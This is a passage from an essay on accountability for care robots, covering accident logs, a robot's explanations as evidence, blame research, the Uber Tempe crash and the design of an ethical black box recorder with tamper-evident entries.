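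Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous" evidence of a power loss, but later admit that a fault in the recorder could also have caused them. The later statement is more convincing, especially since some of the data was already missing. They recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is switched on and working. The paramedic's difficulty in moving the stiff arm was also useful evidence, because a recorder fault wouldn't make the suit stiff.

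The log was also hard to read. The investigators had no exoskeleton expert on their team and wanted software that could plot the data over time or replay it. They thought they should have looked at the log before the interviews to ask better questions. But they warned that starting with a log is risky, because it is persuasive and records only part of what happened.

Of the elements in Bovens's definition of accountability, the trial included information, questions and a judgement on Paul's conduct, but no consequences. The investigators recommended keeping a safe distance from the wearer, making a manager's order to stop work binding, preventing the suit from freezing under load, and adding an alarm for failed muscle sensors. They didn't ask who had approved a suit that could freeze. That omission is reasonable in a safety exercise, but an injured worker would want to know who approved the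 suit.

### A robot's own account as evidence

Robots that can talk may soon give investigators an account of an accident that is easier to read than a table of numbers. In *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* (2025), Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues consider what would happen if a court heard such an account. A robot can't legally be a witness, but the court might accept its account as another way of presenting stored data.

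Salvini and colleagues advise investigators not to assume that a robot's explanation of its decision is accurate, since it may not reflect how the robot actually made the decision. Judges who know little about AI may also trust the explanation more than a human witness. To challenge it, a party usually needs an expert on that particular system, and a patient may not be able to afford one. The best-qualified experts may work for the manufacturer, which could be a party to the same case.

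Evidence can also mislead when a device produced it for another purpose. Salvini and colleagues cite the example of a car that warns drowsy drivers. The maker, to reduce its own liability, might set the alarm to go off at the first possible sign of tiredness, and a court could later treat the alarm as evidence that the driver was unfit to drive. A care robot's explanations could mislead in the same way if a sentence worded for a patient were later used as evidence against a nurse.

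British courts normally presume that a computer was working properly unless someone gives them reason to doubt it. The Post Office scandal showed how dangerous this presumption can be. For years, the Post Office prosecuted branch operators for thefts that appeared only in the records of its faulty accounting software, Horizon. In 2024, Parliament passed a law to quash hundreds of convictions. The operators had been unable to examine the system properly, and the Post Office controlled its records.

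Investigators in the RoboTIPS trials noticed that witnesses described robots as if they were people or animals, for instance as shy. This is a weakness in human testimony about robots, so if a witness says that the robot in Room 102 "ignored" the patient, an investigator should ask what the witness saw it do.

### Who people blame

Psychologists have studied blame more often than accountability. Blame covers only the judgement part of Bovens's definition of accountability, and participants in these experiments usually can't question anyone or impose consequences. But if explanations change whom people blame, they could also influence a complaints panel or a jury.

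In *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour, an idea they got from observing a delivery robot in a hospital. When the robot was more autonomous, people gave more of the credit and blame to it and less to themselves and others. When it explained itself, people blamed the other participants less but didn't blame the robot any less. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was highly autonomous.

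This suggests that an explanation could protect a nurse from unfair blame. But the experiment measured blame among people who worked with the robot, so the robot's manufacturer played little part in the scenario. In Room 102, blaming the robot instead of the nurse would still overlook the people who chose the rule.

More recent evidence casts doubt on whether explanations have much effect. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Gabriel Lima and colleagues ran three studies with 1,153 people on harm caused by AI systems. Whether a system was explainable did not affect how much participants blamed it, its developers or its users. Participants blamed designers and users more when they considered the outcome unfair or harmful. The participants were members of the public judging cases that didn't involve them, so the results may not apply to a patient's daughter who hears an explanation from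 a care robot.

A record can shift blame onto a professional even if an explanation doesn't. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, people acting as jurors were more likely to find against a radiologist who had missed something serious on a scan if an AI had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too. A nurse who dismisses a robot's alarm could be in a similar position. The nurse in Room 102 would be in a better one, as long as the log shows that the robot never alerted her.

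### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks that people who work with automated systems can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame to protect the technology as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Winfield and colleagues quote her as saying that human operators in this position "take on the blame for errors or accidents not entirely in their control". One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and a confused crew had to take control. Much of the attention afterwards went to the pilots' mistakes, although automation had also left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

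In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), Lima and colleagues argue that explanations could weaken accountability in two ways. A system that gives reasons may look like an agent that deserves blame, which draws attention away from its developers. Explanations can also make users and patients seem to have more control over a system than they do, so that others hold them responsible for its mistakes. Designers might take advantage of this. Lima and colleagues therefore favour binding regulation to keep designers from escaping responsibility.

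Their argument applies uncomfortably well to useful explanations. If the robot tells a nurse that her phone can silence its alarms, she can watch the neighbouring rooms more closely. But after the next fall, the hospital can say she knew the alarms could be silenced. If the robot tells a patient that it may miss a fall and that she should ring the bell, the hospital can say she failed to ring it.

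One reply is that some operators are at fault, as Paul partly was. Elish doesn't deny this, since her concern is blame that exceeds a person's control. The experiments give the idea mixed support. Kim and Hinds found that blame moved towards a more autonomous robot, and Lima's later studies found no effect of explainability on blame. But in a 2020 study of fatal car accidents, Edmond Awad and colleagues found that when a human driver and an automated system had both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would.

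People need warnings to stay safe, so withholding them to avoid shifting blame would be a poor solution. A better one would be to judge responsibility by what each person could have changed. The nurse could have checked the room or left her phone at the desk, if anyone had told her why that mattered. Only the manufacturer could have rewritten the rule, and only the hospital could have refused to accept it. An explanation could make this clear by identifying who chose the rule and who can change it.

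### Real cases

It is unclear whether a care robot's log or explanation has mattered in any real complaint, inquiry or court case since 2024, partly because nobody collects such cases in one place. Winfield and colleagues found in 2020 that even data on industrial robots was scarce. A search for "robot" in a US database of workplace accidents since 1984 returned 43 cases, 29 of them fatal. There was more data on surgical robots, with 10,624 reports to the FDA between 2000 and 2013, including 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. There was hardly any on robots in public places. Winfield and colleagues knew that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only from a newspaper report.

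Anyone looking for newer cases would have to search the FDA's device reports, court judgments and news coverage separately. A patrol robot that isn't a medical device might not appear in the FDA's reports, and a privately settled case might not appear in any of the three. Hospitals usually keep incident reports confidential. Finding nothing would therefore be weak evidence that nothing had happened.

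Three patients fell during the robot's trial at El Carme, and the researchers could establish that it had been idle or in another room each time. Establishing such simple facts may turn out to be the most common use of a care robot's log. These facts can show that the robot didn't overlook a fall, but not whether someone should have scheduled more patrols.

Knowing how a machine failed does not always lead to consequences for the failure. The clearest real example is a crash in March 2018, when one of Uber's automated test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's decisions from recorded data. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. When it identified the danger, a feature meant to prevent reactions to false alarms delayed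 braking for one second.

The Board criticised both Uber's safety management and the operator behind the wheel, who had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime, though it reached a settlement with the victim's family. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Despite an unusually detailed public explanation of the software's decisions, only this one employee was convicted of a crime.

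### Patients and caregivers as detectors of bias

Explanations might help people notice when a robot gradually treats some patients worse than others, which may attract less attention than an accident. Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *Personalising Explanations and Explaining Personalisation* (2024), consider robots that adapt their behaviour to each person's needs and preferences, which can introduce bias. They propose that patients and caregivers examine the robot's explanations and judge whether its reasons match their own expectations and values.

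In one example, a patient asks why the robot recommended exercising now rather than in the evening. The robot answers, "Because I think you prefer exercising in the morning", and adds that it would otherwise have suggested the evening. It can also give its evidence that the patient seems happier when exercising in the morning.

The proposal briefly outlines research directions and reports no test with patients or caregivers. Love and colleagues note that explanations of personalisation had been used in tutoring software, recommendation systems and robot mission planning, but not yet in robots that interact with people.

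A patient could probably detect a robot's false belief about her. If she prefers evenings, she can say so, and she may point out that the robot has hardly ever offered her an evening session. Bias is harder to detect because it usually shows only when someone compares patients. Suppose ten men and ten women have the same treatment plan, and the robot offers standing exercises to nine of the men but only five of the women. The robot tells each of the other five women that she seems to prefer sitting. Each might find this plausible, and none would know what the robot had offered the men.

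A therapist or caregiver who looks after all twenty could notice, but the evidence from medicine isn't encouraging. Heat maps that could reveal a biased model didn't help most clinicians in Jabbour's study. In a 2022 study, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that several common kinds of explanation were ineffective at revealing a model's reliance on an irrelevant signal if the user didn't already know what to look for.

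A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could build a known bias into one simulated robot and leave another unbiased. Some caregivers would see explanations of decisions about one resident at a time, while others would see explanations for several similar residents side by side. Researchers would count how often each group noticed the bias and how often it wrongly suspected the unbiased robot. To test accountability, the study should also give caregivers a way to report the problem and record whether anyone changed the robot.

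### One record behind several accounts

Comparing explanations of the same event also matters. After the fall in Room 102, the nurse hears about her phone, the daughter hears about the nurse next door, and an investigator gets the failed condition and the measured distance. All three accounts are true, but the daughter can't tell whether they describe the same scan or whether somebody has left out a fact that matters to her.

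The accounts given to clinicians, caregivers and patients need a common record that nobody tailors to a particular audience. The causal log behind the Málaga robots could form the core of that record, but accountability requires recording more than the robot's conditions.

| Part of the record | Entry for Room 102 |
|---|---|
| Event | A unique number, the room and the time of the scan |
| Measurements | Patient standing; one person in the picture; nearest nurse's phone at three metres |
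| Rule | The exact alarm rule and distance limit in force that night |
| Result | Alarm withheld; no message sent; robot moved to the next room |
| Choices behind the rule | Who wrote it, who approved it and what tests they did |
| Explanations | The exact words each person received, and when |
| Additions by people | The nurse was in Room 103, behind a wall, with the name of whoever established this |

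With this record, a reviewer could mark each statement in an explanation as supported by the record, contradicted by it or absent from it. Nothing in the record would support "It was too dark for the camera." "A nurse was close to you" would match the measured distance, but the reviewer would see that it left out the wall. The record has to keep people's additions separate from measurements, or readers might think the robot had data on the wall.

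In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) propose a draft standard for a device that records a robot's sensor values, movements, camera images and decisions. They suggest that the same data could help a robot answer "Why did you just do that?" Each recorder must also store the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, so an injured patient would have at least one person to ask.

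But in the draft, every field about what the robot sensed, did or decided is optional, including the field for a decision and its reason. A manufacturer could therefore follow the format without recording why the alarm did not sound. To have that reason recorded for Room 102, a hospital would have to require the decision field and define a code for a withheld alarm.

The recorder also overwrites its oldest entries when it is full. If it had room for a million entries and wrote one every second, the scan in Room 102 would disappear in less than twelve days, perhaps before the daughter complained. The hospital should immediately copy the entries around any fall or complaint to separate storage. Since some complaints arrive late, it would be safer to keep the record of every withheld alarm much longer than routine sensor data.

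Someone could also tamper with an entry. The draft adds a checksum to each one, a short code calculated from its contents. The type it specifies can reveal accidental damage but isn't designed to guard against deliberate changes. A cryptographic hash would be better, because nobody can feasibly change an entry and keep the same code. Adding a secret random number to each entry would stop people from working out its contents from the code by trying likely values. If the robot sent the code to an outside body straight after the scan and printed it on every explanation, the daughter could check that hers referred to the same entry as the nurse's. An investigator with access to the full entry could confirm that nobody had changed it since, but not that it was correct in the first place.

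Not everyone should see the whole record, because it reveals where nurses were and what patients did at night. The nurse and the daughter could each see the parts that concern them, while an independent reviewer sees everything. Neither the hospital nor the manufacturer should choose this reviewer alone or control the only copy of the record, since either might have to answer for the fall. *project information*, a page by the RoboTIPS team, describes the recorder's purpose as contributing to reconciliation, so that one accident doesn't put people off social robots altogether. The reviewer should also be able to pass a finding to someone who can order compensation for the patient's broken wrist or a new alarm rule.
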